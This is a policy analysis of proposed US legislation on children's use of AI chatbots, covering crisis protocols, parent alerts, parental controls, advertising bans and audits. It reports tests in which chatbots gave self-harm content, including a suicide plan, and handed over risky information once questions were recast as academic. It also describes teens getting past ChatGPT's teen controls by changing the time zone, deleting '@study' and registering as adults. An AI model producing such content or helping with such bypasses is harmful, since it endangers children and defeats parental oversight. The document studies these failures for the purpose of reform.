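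All of these results come from tests with invented teenagers. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on how accurately consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in live conversations, and none that examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarizes the closest evidence about actual children, a survey of 3,466 American adolescents. In that survey, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are high, but they depend on what the teenagers remembered and how they understood the question.

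### Support in the conversation

Once the provider or chatbot determines that a child has expressed suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm herself or others, the protocol must offer "timely in-service support", which the bill doesn't describe. Clinicians commonly assess how severe and immediate the danger is, according to Zuromski and colleagues, and may then make a safety plan with the patient. The plan lists her warning signs, ways to cope, people she can contact and ways to keep lethal means out of reach.

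A chatbot that helped a child write such a plan might violate the bill's ban on treating a child's mental health problems. A cautious company could respond to both rules by having its chatbot express sympathy and give a phone number. Congress should clarify that crisis support under the protocol doesn't count as treatment.

Sympathy alone doesn't make a reply appropriate. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots consistently rated warm or validating possible responses to suicidal patients higher than expert suicidologists did, even when the experts considered those responses clinically inappropriate. In another study, only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

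The worst chatbot replies put a child in more danger. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 tests, 44% of ChatGPT's replies to the 13-year-old persona interested in self-harm were harmful, and one was a suicide plan. In newer tests, Mock and colleagues still found failure rates close to 75% in responses to self-harm, though these rates include missed chances to help as well as encouragement.

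The protocol must also ensure that the chatbot doesn't "prompt a user to circumvent" its safety measures, for example by telling a child that it could answer if she said the question was for a story. Users often think of this workaround themselves. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which researchers first described themselves to chatbots as being at high risk, then recast their questions as academic. Most of the models gave the information requested in fewer than two further turns. This rule wouldn't cover that failure, although the bill's ban on content that encourages suicide might.

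Even excellent support may have limited effects. Text conversations with human crisis counselors reduce distress in the short term, and young people find them helpful, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether these conversations reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior.

### Referral, and what to do when a child refuses it

The protocol must include a "clear referral to appropriate external crisis resources". In the United States, the obvious resource is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls and texts. A study of 29 chatbots found that most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

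Giving a child the correct crisis line number may not help either. In interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, nobody reported contacting a crisis line, even though the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. No comparable research exists for children. Zuromski and colleagues propose studying a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the child directly to a human counselor. They work for Crisis Text Line, a counseling service that might receive the handoffs, but they present the idea as untested.

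If a child "continues to express" suicidal thoughts or an intent to cause harm, the bill requires the provider only to "consider and document" clinical best practices for further intervention. A company could document that it had considered a handoff and then repeat the same phone number. The protocol does not require the company to call emergency services, even when a child says she is about to kill herself.

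Current chatbots often give up when a teenager refuses help. In tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots failed to address a teenager's reliance on them 17.6 percentage points more often when she declined outside support than when she accepted it. With the teen instruction, the difference was only 1.6 points, so this may be one of the easier failures to fix.

The models' written reasoning suggests why this happens. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but skipped or delayed a step required by the clinicians' criteria, almost always because the teenager had already said no. The automated judge failed 68% of the replies that followed, compared with 14% when the reasoning identified the risk and planned every required step. Some of that gap may exist because the risks that models identify are easier to handle, but a provider could still instruct its chatbot to bring up help again after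 a refusal. Outside chatbots, asking people what stops them from seeking help and gently addressing it has shown promise.

Responding safely to a child in crisis is harder in long conversations. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased from turn to turn, and Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT became less safe for teenagers in extended conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but gave no results. Mock and colleagues allowed 20 exchanges, which is enough to show a chatbot yielding to pressure but reveals little about how it would respond to a teenager who has confided in it for months.

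### When a provider must tell a parent

A provider must notify a parent "as soon as feasibly possible" if the provider or the chatbot determines that a child is at imminent risk of suicide, or "will suffer or has suffered a covered harm" in connection with using the chatbot. The bill doesn't set a deadline in hours. The notice can go by email, text message or push alert. The duty applies only to a child who is "subject to parental settings" or whose account is linked to a parent's.

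The second trigger is very wide in some ways and oddly narrow in others, as these invented cases show:

| What the provider determines | Must it notify a parent? |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old with no linked parent intends to kill herself tonight | No |
| A 15-year-old with a linked parent intends to kill herself tonight | Yes |
| A linked 16-year-old lost $200 by following the chatbot's investment advice | Probably |
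| A linked 17-year-old had an eating disorder last year that the chatbot's diet advice caused | Yes |
| A linked 13-year-old began cutting herself before she ever used the chatbot and isn't suicidal | Probably not |

The duty to alert parents covers financial losses and harm that is already over, so a provider might have to send an urgent alert about a bad purchase. But it applies only to harm the chatbot caused, so the provider might not have to tell parents that their 13-year-old is cutting herself. To send an alert, the provider would also have to conclude that its own product had harmed a child and tell her parents so in writing, which gives it a strong reason not to reach that conclusion.

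The sponsors describe a more sensible standard. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff refers to prompt notice when a minor is at risk of "imminent harm, including suicidal ideation or self-harm", which would cover cutting but not a bad purchase. Congress could replace the second trigger with serious self-harm or danger to life, regardless of cause.

The bill makes an exception if there is "a reasonable basis, as determined by the Commission", to believe that notice is not in the child's best interest. The FTC can't assess individual parents in the middle of a crisis, so it would presumably have to write general rules in advance. It has no deadline for doing so, and it has far more experience with misleading advertisements than with child abuse. Until it acted, a provider with good reason to fear a parent's reaction couldn't be sure it was allowed to withhold notice.

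When a parent sets up controls or links the accounts, the bill also requires a clear, age-appropriate disclosure to the child that a parent may receive these alerts. It doesn't require a reminder, so a 16-year-old might be relying on a message she saw at 13.

### The alerts companies already send

OpenAI began alerting parents before any federal law required it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), its software passes possible cases of self-harm to a small team of trained reviewers, who contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. In July 2026, the company began alerting parents when it deactivates a linked account over violence, as OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) explains, and in August it added alerts for disordered eating.

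The alerts briefly describe the type of concern and never include the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, but the parent finds out. Teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account get the other teen protections but no alerts, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced a similar system in July for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. A person reviews every conversation the software flags, and Meta alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services about conversations with its chatbot. It already contacts them about posts on its social networks, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide last year.

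There is little public information about how well the chatbot alerts work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* noted that outsiders didn't know how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive or how often the system missed a child in crisis. It warned that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

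Outside tests of ChatGPT's alerts have been discouraging. In November 2025, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, and the alerts took at least 24 hours to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The group tested again after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. On one account, a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about hurting herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

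OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Its help page warns that alerts may not work for up to a few hours after linking, which could explain some of the missing alerts if testing began soon after the accounts were linked. The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts is also easy to misread, because one conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert. Still, a parent who links an account because she is worried about her child that night would want alerts to work immediately.

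### How many alerts would be false

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 children with linked accounts, and 1,000 of them are at imminent risk in a given month. Its detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All of these numbers are assumed. If the company alerted a parent every time the detector flagged a child, it would send 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, and miss 100 children at risk. Only about one alert in 12 would be correct.

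The assumed share of children at risk is at least plausible. WSB-TV's *Parents grapple with AI safety for children after teen's death* reported, based on OpenAI's data, that over 1 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. That is a little over one in 1,000, even of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026. But the figure covers users of all ages, and signs of planning don't always mean imminent danger.

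A company can change the balance by moving the threshold, the score at which its detector flags a conversation. The other two rows in this table are also assumed:

| Threshold | At-risk children found | At-risk children missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 70%, flags 0.1% of the rest) | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle (catches 90%, flags 1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
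| Loose (catches 97%, flags 5%) | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one would find 70 more children and send 39,960 more false alerts, about 571 for each child found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good a true alert does and how much harm a false one does. If *B* is the benefit of a true alert, *C* the cost of a false one and *p* the probability that the child is really at risk, an alert does more good than harm on average when:

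$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a true alert does 50 times as much good as a false one does harm, the company should notify a parent whenever the probability that the child is in danger is above about 2%. If the ratio is only 10 to 1, the threshold rises to about 9%. The bill doesn't specify which threshold to use. It would penalize a company for failing to notify a parent but not for raising a false alarm, so most companies would probably set the threshold low. OpenAI and Meta both say they would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than miss a child in danger.

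Human review can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose reviewers at the middle threshold confirm 95% of the correct flags and dismiss 90% of the false ones. Parents would then receive 855 true alerts and 999 false ones, so nearly half the alerts would be correct. But the reviewers would also dismiss flags for 45 children in danger, bringing the total missed to 145. Reviewing all 10,890 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take 1,815 hours a month, which is the work of roughly 11 full-time reviewers. One critic told Engadget that it was hard to imagine OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly, and asked how many chats the company flags and how long each review takes.

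Review also takes time, and it means strangers would read the private conversations of thousands of children who were not in danger. A company could send an alert immediately when a child describes a plan to kill herself tonight, and reserve review for ambiguous cases. The bill seems to allow this, though the FTC would have to decide whether a day's delay for review is "as soon as feasibly possible".

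### The dispute over telling parents

Unlike a chatbot, a parent can sit with a suicidal child, lock up pills or a gun, and drive her to a hospital. Zuromski and colleagues write that clinicians commonly encourage suicidal young people to involve a parent or another trusted adult, and that many parents don't know their children use chatbots. Without an alert, parents may depend on the chatbot to send the child to them, and Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT steered him away from them. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts because he believes that, although teenagers have a right to privacy, "parents need to be informed if their teen may be at risk".

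The main objection to alerting parents is that some parents are the danger. A girl may be suicidal because her stepfather abuses her, and the alert may go to his phone. A gay teenager may have come out to a chatbot but not to his hostile family. An alert that mentions only "a serious self-harm concern" wouldn't reveal that he is gay, but it could lead his family to question him until they find out. The bill doesn't limit what the alert may contain, so a provider could attach the conversation. Congress could prevent that by limiting the alert to what a parent needs to keep the child safe.

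Under the criteria that clinicians helped write for Mock and colleagues, a chatbot should consider that the adults around a teenager may be unsafe or unavailable, and should suggest a realistic route to protection. It is not known whether chatbots can tell which homes are unsafe. Asking the child would help, but a child who is afraid of her mother could give the same answer as one who just doesn't want her mother to know.

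Other children may stop confiding if they know about the alerts. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that telling a professional about self-harm will lead to a call home. Zuromski and colleagues list the same fear among the barriers that keep suicidal young people from getting help, and cite work with adults suggesting that such barriers lead some people to chatbots. A teenager could avoid the alerts by using a friend's account, picking a chatbot without linked accounts or saying nothing to anyone. The company would then also lose its chance to offer her a crisis line.

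No study has measured how many children alerts protect or how many they discourage from talking, so neither side can show that its concern matters more. Human therapists, who face the same conflict, generally keep what a teenager tells them confidential but explain at the start that they will break that confidence if the teenager's life is in danger. The bill's first trigger follows that practice, and the case for it is strong because a child can die if no alert is sent. The second trigger goes further by requiring alerts about harms that are minor or long past, which gives children more reason to keep quiet and does little to protect them.

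Congress could keep the alerts and still reduce the risk to children in dangerous homes. It could let a provider withhold an alert when a trained reviewer has documented grounds to fear abuse, and require the provider to contact emergency services or a child protection agency instead if the danger is immediate. It could also let families name a second adult in advance, such as a grandmother or school counselor. OpenAI already lets adults choose a trusted contact for this purpose, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian.

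### The limit on using crisis data

The bill would let providers use data from the crisis protocol only to detect a crisis, respond to it and refer "the specific user" to help. They couldn't use it for advertising, product development, training AI systems or any other commercial purpose. This protection is valuable because a company could otherwise use the record of a child's crisis to sell her something or train its next model.

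But under the same rule, if a detector missed a suicidal boy because he used new slang, engineers couldn't train it on his conversation, even after removing his name. Zuromski and colleagues think detectors need frequent updates because the language young people use about suicide changes quickly. They also want researchers to build tests from real conversations rather than invented ones where possible.

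The limit may also cover conversations that involve no crisis. It applies to any data "collected or processed in connection with" the protocol, and a detector has to scan every conversation to find the dangerous ones. Read literally, the limit would bar a company from training on any child's conversations, although another part of the bill lets parents decide whether to allow such training.

The restriction on sharing is a more urgent problem. A provider may transfer crisis data to a third party only as necessary for the "notifications described in this paragraph", and those notifications go only to parents. A company might therefore break the law by telling an ambulance service where to find a child, or by passing her conversation to a crisis counselor so that she doesn't have to start again. Congress should explicitly allow both kinds of sharing. It should also let providers use crisis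 conversations to test and improve their detectors after removing anything that identifies the child.

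## Giving parents controls and limiting advertising and data use

Crisis alerts would reach only parents who had set up controls or linked their account to their child's. Section 4(a)(7) of the U.S. Senate text would require every provider to build those controls and offer them through a web browser or a separate app, so that a parent could supervise the chatbot without installing it. They would let a parent:

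- control whether, and how much, the chatbot uses memory;
- decide whether the company may train the chatbot on the child's personal information, and on which information;
- control the preferences for how the chatbot interacts with the child;
- set limits on the length and time of day of use;
- limit or switch off each distinct feature;
- see the name of each chatbot the child talks to and how long each interaction lasts;
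- lock the settings with a PIN, and get an alert when anyone enters a wrong PIN or tries to unlink the child's account; and
- shut out a child under 13.

The third item is vague but could be the most useful, because in Kirk's trial a chatbot's manner affected attachment more than its memory did. A provider could let parents choose a plainer, less affectionate personality.

The last item seems to be a switch for parents rather than a ban on young children, because the bill lists it among the tools a parent can use. A ban would outlaw talking toys for six-year-olds. The switch stops at 13, so a mother who wanted to keep her 14-year-old off a companion app would have to turn off every feature or set the time limit to zero. More than a third of American 9-year-olds have already tried a chatbot, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*.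 That figure is rough, because the survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 probably included fewer than 200 nine-year-olds.

Providers would have to promote these tools to parents "actively and regularly", with reminders and tutorials. This is easy once a parent has linked an account, but harder when a 15-year-old signs up with her own email address and the company doesn't know who her parents are. The company could ask her to invite a parent, or advertise to parents in general.

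Providers would also have to test their designs regularly with representative samples of children and parents, and document the resulting decisions. For example, a company could ask 100 parents to set a 9 p.m. cutoff without help. If 30 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 22% and 40%, which is precise enough to show the settings screen needs work.

If anyone else changed a setting that a parent had configured, the provider would have to tell the parent as soon as feasible, but would not have to prevent the change. A parent who turned off a safeguard could still sue, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that the parent had accepted the risk.

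### What a parent would not see

A report to a parent under the bill might read "ChatGPT, 48 minutes" without showing whether the child had spent the time on algebra or a breakup. The report would be more useful on a platform with named characters, since a parent could guess the purpose of a character called "Jealous Boyfriend". The bill neither requires providers to show parents the conversations nor forbids them from doing so.

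The bill also would not require a parent's consent before a child opened an account. COPPA already requires that consent for younger children, so this gap mostly affects teenagers. The bill sets no defaults for the parental settings either. If nobody linked an account, the company would decide whether to turn on memory for a 14-year-old's chatbot and, in most cases, whether to use her conversations to train its next model.

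Curtis and Schiff supported much closer supervision in the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026). As introduced, it would require a "family account" for any user the company knows is under 13. A teenager would need a parent's verifiable consent to open an account, and the parent could choose a family account for the teenager. Parents with family accounts could read "a full record" of the child's conversations and analyze them with software. They could also limit the child's time and the chatbot's memory, block purchases, and turn off notifications and rewards. Companies would have to close existing accounts of known minors whose parents had not taken the required step.

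Family accounts would start at the most protective settings. If a parent consented to an ordinary account for a teenager, most of these settings would be fixed at that level. The most protective time limit would literally be zero minutes, but the sponsors presumably mean the strictest limit a company offers.

Unlike the SAFE KIDS Act, the CHATBOT Act would not require companies to estimate users' ages. It would apply when a company knows a user is a minor or when the circumstances fairly imply it. It also exempts educational products, so an AI tutor that covers every school subject could avoid its rules but not the SAFE KIDS Act's.

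### The dispute over family accounts

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, Cruz argued that the rapid development of chatbots had "left many parents in the dark". The committee's one-page summary, *CHATBOT Act*, adds that long conversations make a chatbot more likely to behave unsafely, so parents should be able to limit time and memory. The bill's supporters ranged from the American Federation of Teachers to the America First Policy Institute. The sponsors' case has some force, since Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine both talked to chatbots for months, and a parent who can read the conversations may notice something an automated alert misses.

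The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposes family accounts. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would impose one invasive style of supervision on families with very different children, giving an 8-year-old and a high school senior the same monitoring system. The stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people suing the family, and could also be accessed during a family dispute. Mullin also objects to extending COPPA's consent rule to teenagers, since a 17-year-old needs no such permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia.

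Some of this is overstated. Chatbots commonly save conversations, so the archive often already exists. The CHATBOT Act would give a second person access to it and software to search it, and a "full" record might have to include conversations the teenager had deleted. The comparison to a library book is also imperfect, because a chatbot can store details about a teenager and prompt her to share more. But the objection to monitoring is strong for older teenagers. A 16-year-old may need to ask about contraception or a parent's drinking, and that parent may be the one with the family account.

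Supporters can reply that parents of teenagers don't have to choose a family account. Mullin answers that every family would still have to go through the consent process, and that companies would need a way to check that the adult was the parent. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill unanimously in August, with family accounts and parental consent still in it, according to its *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

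The SAFE KIDS Act seems better for older teenagers, because it lets a parent set limits without reading every conversation. The case for letting parents read conversations is much stronger for an 8-year-old. COPPA gives parents the right to review a young child's data, and Congress could require providers to offer that review in the parental settings, where parents would find it.

### How many parents use controls

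A survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026), a nonprofit whose members include Google and TikTok, suggests that many parents would never use these tools. It covered 2,003 children aged 10 to 17 and 2,003 parents in the United States and Australia. Among families with smartphone access, 49% had parental controls on the phone, while 68% had at least one household rule about phone use.

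Use of chatbot controls may be lower, because a parent has to set them up separately for each company. Some parents also don't know that their children use generative AI. In the same survey, 38% of children said they had used it in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had. Parents could avoid some of the setup if every chatbot had to follow a limit set once on the phone, but the bill doesn't require providers to accept settings from a phone's operating system.

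Where families did use controls, 81% to 86% of parents and children said they worked, depending on the control. But a control can work as designed without making a child safer, and there is no good evidence yet on whether chatbot controls reduce harm.

Providers could produce some, because the bill would have them send reminders to parents anyway. A company could choose at random which parents got a reminder first. Suppose 30% of the reminded families then set a nighttime limit, compared with 10% of the others, and that 14% of children in the reminded families used the chatbot after midnight, compared with 16% of the others. The effect of the limit, in families that set one because of the reminder, would be:

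$$\frac{14\%-16\%}{30\%-10\%}=-0.10$$

In these invented results, the limit reduced late-night use by 10 percentage points in those families. The calculation assumes that the reminder worked only through the limit. If the reminder also led some parents to talk to their children about sleep, the 10 points would include the effect of those conversations. The company would also have to ask the children whether they had moved to another chatbot.

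### How children get around controls

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in August and September 2026 and found several ways around its controls. A teenager could get around Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT at times a parent chooses, by changing the time zone on her device. Study Hours start new chats in a tutoring mode and put "@study" before each message. Deleting "@study" once turned that mode off for the rest of the chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

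Consumer Reports noted that children could also avoid the controls by signing up again with a different email address or using ChatGPT without logging in. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, a user who wasn't logged in would still get the children's version, but without the limits a parent had set.

Registering as an adult also got around the teen protections. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 messages over seven days, in which they discussed middle school, puberty and locker combinations. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never turned on the protections. The bill would make it much riskier for the company to ignore such evidence of a user's age.

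Under the bill, the company might not have to tell anyone about the time zone trick, because the teenager hasn't modified the parent's setting. The FTC would collect reports of "significant failures" of parental settings, and the trick could well count as one. Common Sense Media recommends enforcing the parent's schedule regardless of the clock on the child's device.

### Current settings compared with the bill

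ChatGPT already has many of the settings the bill would require. The table compares the bill's list with OpenAI's help page as of late October 2026.

| The bill's requirement | ChatGPT's parental controls |
|---|---|
| Control memory | A switch for saved memories, usually on by default |
| Control training on the child's data | A switch, on by default, with no choice of which information |
| Control how the chatbot interacts | Partly, through a sensitive-content filter and Study mode |
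| Limit length and time of day | Quiet Hours, but no daily time limit |
| Switch off each feature | Switches for voice, images, health and some others, but not for search |
| See chatbot names and durations | Not listed |
| PIN and alerts | No PIN listed, but the parent learns if the teenager unlinks |
| Shut out a child under 13 | No switch, though ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13 |

OpenAI would therefore have to add a daily time limit, a usage report and a PIN, and give parents finer control over training. It might also have to make changes to settings take effect faster. According to the help page, a new setting may apply only to new conversations, so a teenager could keep the old settings by continuing an old chat.

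In 2025 Google opened Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through its Family Link service. Those parents can turn Gemini off, a control similar to the final tool in the bill. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Committee, wrongly lists Gemini as a chatbot that children under 13 may not use. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page lists a risk assessment that rated "Gemini Under 13" high risk.

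Meta announced in October 2025 that parents could block its AI characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. Parents would learn more from topics than from the names and durations the bill requires, without seeing every message. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

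### A ban on all advertising to children

Section 5(a) would forbid a provider "to engage in advertising to child users", including through product placement in a conversation. The ban has no exception for labeled advertisements or for those that use no personal data. Section 5(b) would separately ban advertising to children based on their activity across different companies' services, which the first ban already seems to cover. The second ban could still apply if a court struck down the first.

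The ban may reach much further than chatbots. The bill defines a "user" as someone who accesses a chatbot "or products provided by a provider of an AI chatbot". Google and Meta both provide chatbots, so read literally, the ban would also cover advertisements to children on YouTube and Instagram. Since the bill treats unverified users as children, it might also ban advertisements beside a Google search by an adult who hadn't signed in. The sponsors probably didn't intend the ban to be this broad. They could limit it to advertising within a chatbot or based on conversations with one.

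The CHATBOT Act as introduced is much more permissive. It would ban advertising based on a minor's personal data but still allow ads that respond to the child's latest message or depend only on the child's age. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026) notes that this is not a blanket ban.

OpenAI says on its help pages that it does not show advertisements to teenagers, and Common Sense Media saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But its testers found no such commitment in OpenAI's privacy and legal documents. New teen accounts also came with personalized advertising switched on, a setting that lets OpenAI use conversations, memory and location. A teenager with an adult account can receive advertisements.

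The bill would bar OpenAI from showing advertisements to any user it hasn't verified as an adult, including people who aren't logged in. A new California law will require the company to turn off the advertising and marketing settings for teenagers in that state.

Google and Meta have mostly limited targeting rather than advertising itself. Google announced in 2021 that it would stop targeting advertisements to people under 18 by age, gender or interests. In 2023 Meta stopped letting advertisers target teenagers by anything except age and location. In late 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertisements. Limits on targeting would not satisfy section 5(a), which also covers untargeted advertisements. Both companies would have to stop showing advertisements in their chatbots to anyone they hadn't verified as an adult and, on the literal reading,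 in their other products too.

### A 15-year-old asks about running shoes

The bill doesn't define "advertising", so it's hard to tell when a chatbot's product recommendation becomes an advertisement. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has flat feet, $80 and her first track meet in a month, and asks which running shoes to buy. A useful answer has to name some products. The table shows how the two bills would probably apply.

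| What the company does | SAFE KIDS Act | CHATBOT Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Names three suitable shoes, with no payment from anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adds photos, prices and links to shops, also unpaid | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Earns a commission if she buys through a link | Probably banned | Probably allowed |
| Puts one brand first because the brand paid, and labels it | Banned | Probably allowed |
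| Shows her a shoe advertisement next week because it remembers her question | Banned | Banned |
| Gives her question to an advertising network, which shows her shoes on a game site | Unclear, even with a parent's consent | Probably banned |

The second row describes current practice. On the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds, Common Sense Media often saw product recommendations with photos, prices and links to buy. It did not report that anyone had paid for the recommendations. A cautious company might remove the links anyway, because the bill's rule on emotional manipulation also lists the "facilitation of product advertising", and a link to a shop arguably facilitates advertising.

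The third and fourth rows show why a ban is reasonable. The girl has described her feet and her nerves about the race, so she may trust the answer as she would a coach's, and a small "sponsored" label may not change that. Congress could define advertising as promoting a product for money or anything else of value, or promoting the provider's own products. A ban using that definition would let the chatbot give her honest advice but stop the company from profiting by steering her to one brand.

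### Selling, sharing and using children's data

Section 5(c) would bar providers from selling or sharing a child's personal information without verifiable parental consent, except when they must respond to a court or assist law enforcement. Selling includes any transfer for money or something else of value. But the bill defines sharing narrowly, which also weakens its limits on age data, so a company could give a child's conversations to another AI developer for free without parental consent.

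The consent rule fits poorly with the advertising ban. A parent could apparently consent to a chatbot company sharing her daughter's question about shoes with an advertising network. But the bill defines sharing as being for a kind of advertising that section 5(b) bans outright. A company could argue that the ban doesn't apply because only the game site, which is not a chatbot provider, would be advertising to the daughter. The sponsors could prevent this by banning the sharing of children's data for advertising even when a parent consents.

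The bill's definition of selling contains no exception for a merger or bankruptcy. If the buyer of a company like Character.AI received children's accounts, the seller might need consent from every child's parent. It could instead delete the children's data, which would protect their privacy but erase things they wanted to keep.

The heading of section 5(c) refers to a ban on the "sale, sharing, or use" of children's information, but the sentence that creates the duty covers only selling and sharing. Courts may consult a heading when the text is ambiguous, but they don't normally let it add a prohibition. The FTC could respond that the text also requires consent before "such sale, sharing, or use". Still, the better reading is that a company could use a child's information internally without consent.

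The default setting matters most for training. OpenAI trains on teenagers' conversations unless the teenager or a linked parent opts out, and Common Sense Media notes that a later request to delete data applies only to future training. Apart from its limit on crisis data, the bill would leave this arrangement in place because it gives parents a control without specifying the default.

Congress could turn off AI training on children's conversations by default and let parents turn it on. Requiring consent for every use of a child's information would go too far, since a chatbot uses that information whenever it answers her. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit training on minors' conversations. EFF supports that kind of limit but thinks it should protect adults too.

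Section 5(d) would stop a company from denying a child access to a chatbot because a parent won't let it, for example, sell the child's conversations. The company also couldn't require a child to provide more information than is reasonably necessary to use the product. This is a sensible rule, but its wording conflicts with COPPA. The bill would forbid a provider to make a child's access depend on parental consent for the "use" of personal information, while COPPA requires that consent before a company collects information from a 10-year-old. The CHATBOT Act's consent requirement for teenagers would cause the same conflict if Congress passed both bills. An exception for consent that another federal law requires would resolve both conflicts.

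Section 5(e) bans designs that mislead children or parents or make safety and privacy settings hard to find, understand or keep on. A large "Accept all" button with the option to refuse hidden three menus away would clearly violate this rule. It is less clear whether the label on ChatGPT's switch for training on a teenager's conversations would. The switch is called "Improve the model for everyone", and a parent might leave it on without realizing what it does. The interface tests that the bill requires could settle this if the company asked parents to explain the switch in their own words.

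## Auditing a chatbot's child safety each year

Companies do most of the testing described so far on their own products. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long dismissed online platforms' reports about themselves as public relations. Section 7 of the U.S. Senate text would add an outside check by requiring every provider to undergo and pay for an independent audit each year, with no exemption for small companies.

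### What the auditor would examine

The auditor would use controlled test accounts to see how the chatbot responds to children. Some tests would be adversarial, with testers trying to make the safeguards fail. The auditor would also judge whether the provider had assessed its risks properly and check compliance with the rest of the bill, including parental settings, data handling and the crisis protocol.

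An auditor could check crisis alerts, for example, by linking 100 test accounts to invented parents, sending a message about suicide from each account and counting the alerts. Common Sense Media's testers received no alerts from more than a dozen accounts. Even if all 100 alerts arrived, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

Test accounts are less useful for checking how a company handles data. They can't show whether it trains its models on children's crisis conversations, so an auditor would have to inspect its systems and records. The bill doesn't expressly give auditors access to them.

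It also keeps real conversations out of the tests. This protects children's privacy, but an auditor would have trouble finding out how many suicidal children the company's detector missed. The company could supply totals, such as the number of alerts it sent each month, but those wouldn't include the children it never noticed.

The bill doesn't specify who sets up the test accounts. If the provider set them up, it could recognize them and give them a safer version of the chatbot. The FTC should require auditors to open at least some accounts without telling the provider.

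### What the FTC, the public and researchers would see

The provider, not the auditor, would send the audit report to the FTC. The report would have to include the audit's main observations, areas for improvement and recommendations, but not a conclusion on whether the provider complied. The bill doesn't specify who writes the report, so a provider could soften the auditor's findings, although it would risk a penalty if it willfully misled the FTC. Congress could prevent this by requiring the auditor to send the full report directly to the FTC.

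That report would be confidential, even under the Freedom of Information Act, though the FTC could share it with other agencies for law enforcement. The public would get a redacted summary on the provider's website, a "high-level summary" in an FTC registry and a yearly FTC report on industry trends. A parent might learn that a third of chatbots failed to send crisis alerts, but not whether her son's chatbot was one of them.

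On request, the FTC would have to give qualified researchers audit methods, industry statistics, anonymized case studies and data on which safeguards work. It could also let them analyze anonymized audit data if they agreed not to identify any provider. Researchers could therefore show that a common safeguard didn't work, but they couldn't use the anonymized data to warn parents about the worst chatbot.

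Section 7 doesn't require a provider to follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't, though the duty to mitigate risks would still apply.

### A timetable for one provider

This timetable assumes that the next Congress passes the same text and that it becomes law on March 1, 2027. The bill gives no date for the first audit, so the timetable also assumes that an existing provider takes the whole first year.

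| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The bill becomes law |
| August 28, 2027 | The duties begin, and the FTC's incident-reporting system is due |
| August 28, 2028 | The provider completes its first audit |
| November 26, 2028 | The audit report is due at the FTC |
| February 24, 2029 | The provider's public summary and the FTC's registry entry are due |
| November 26, 2029 | The FTC's report on industry trends is due, if this was the first audit report it received |

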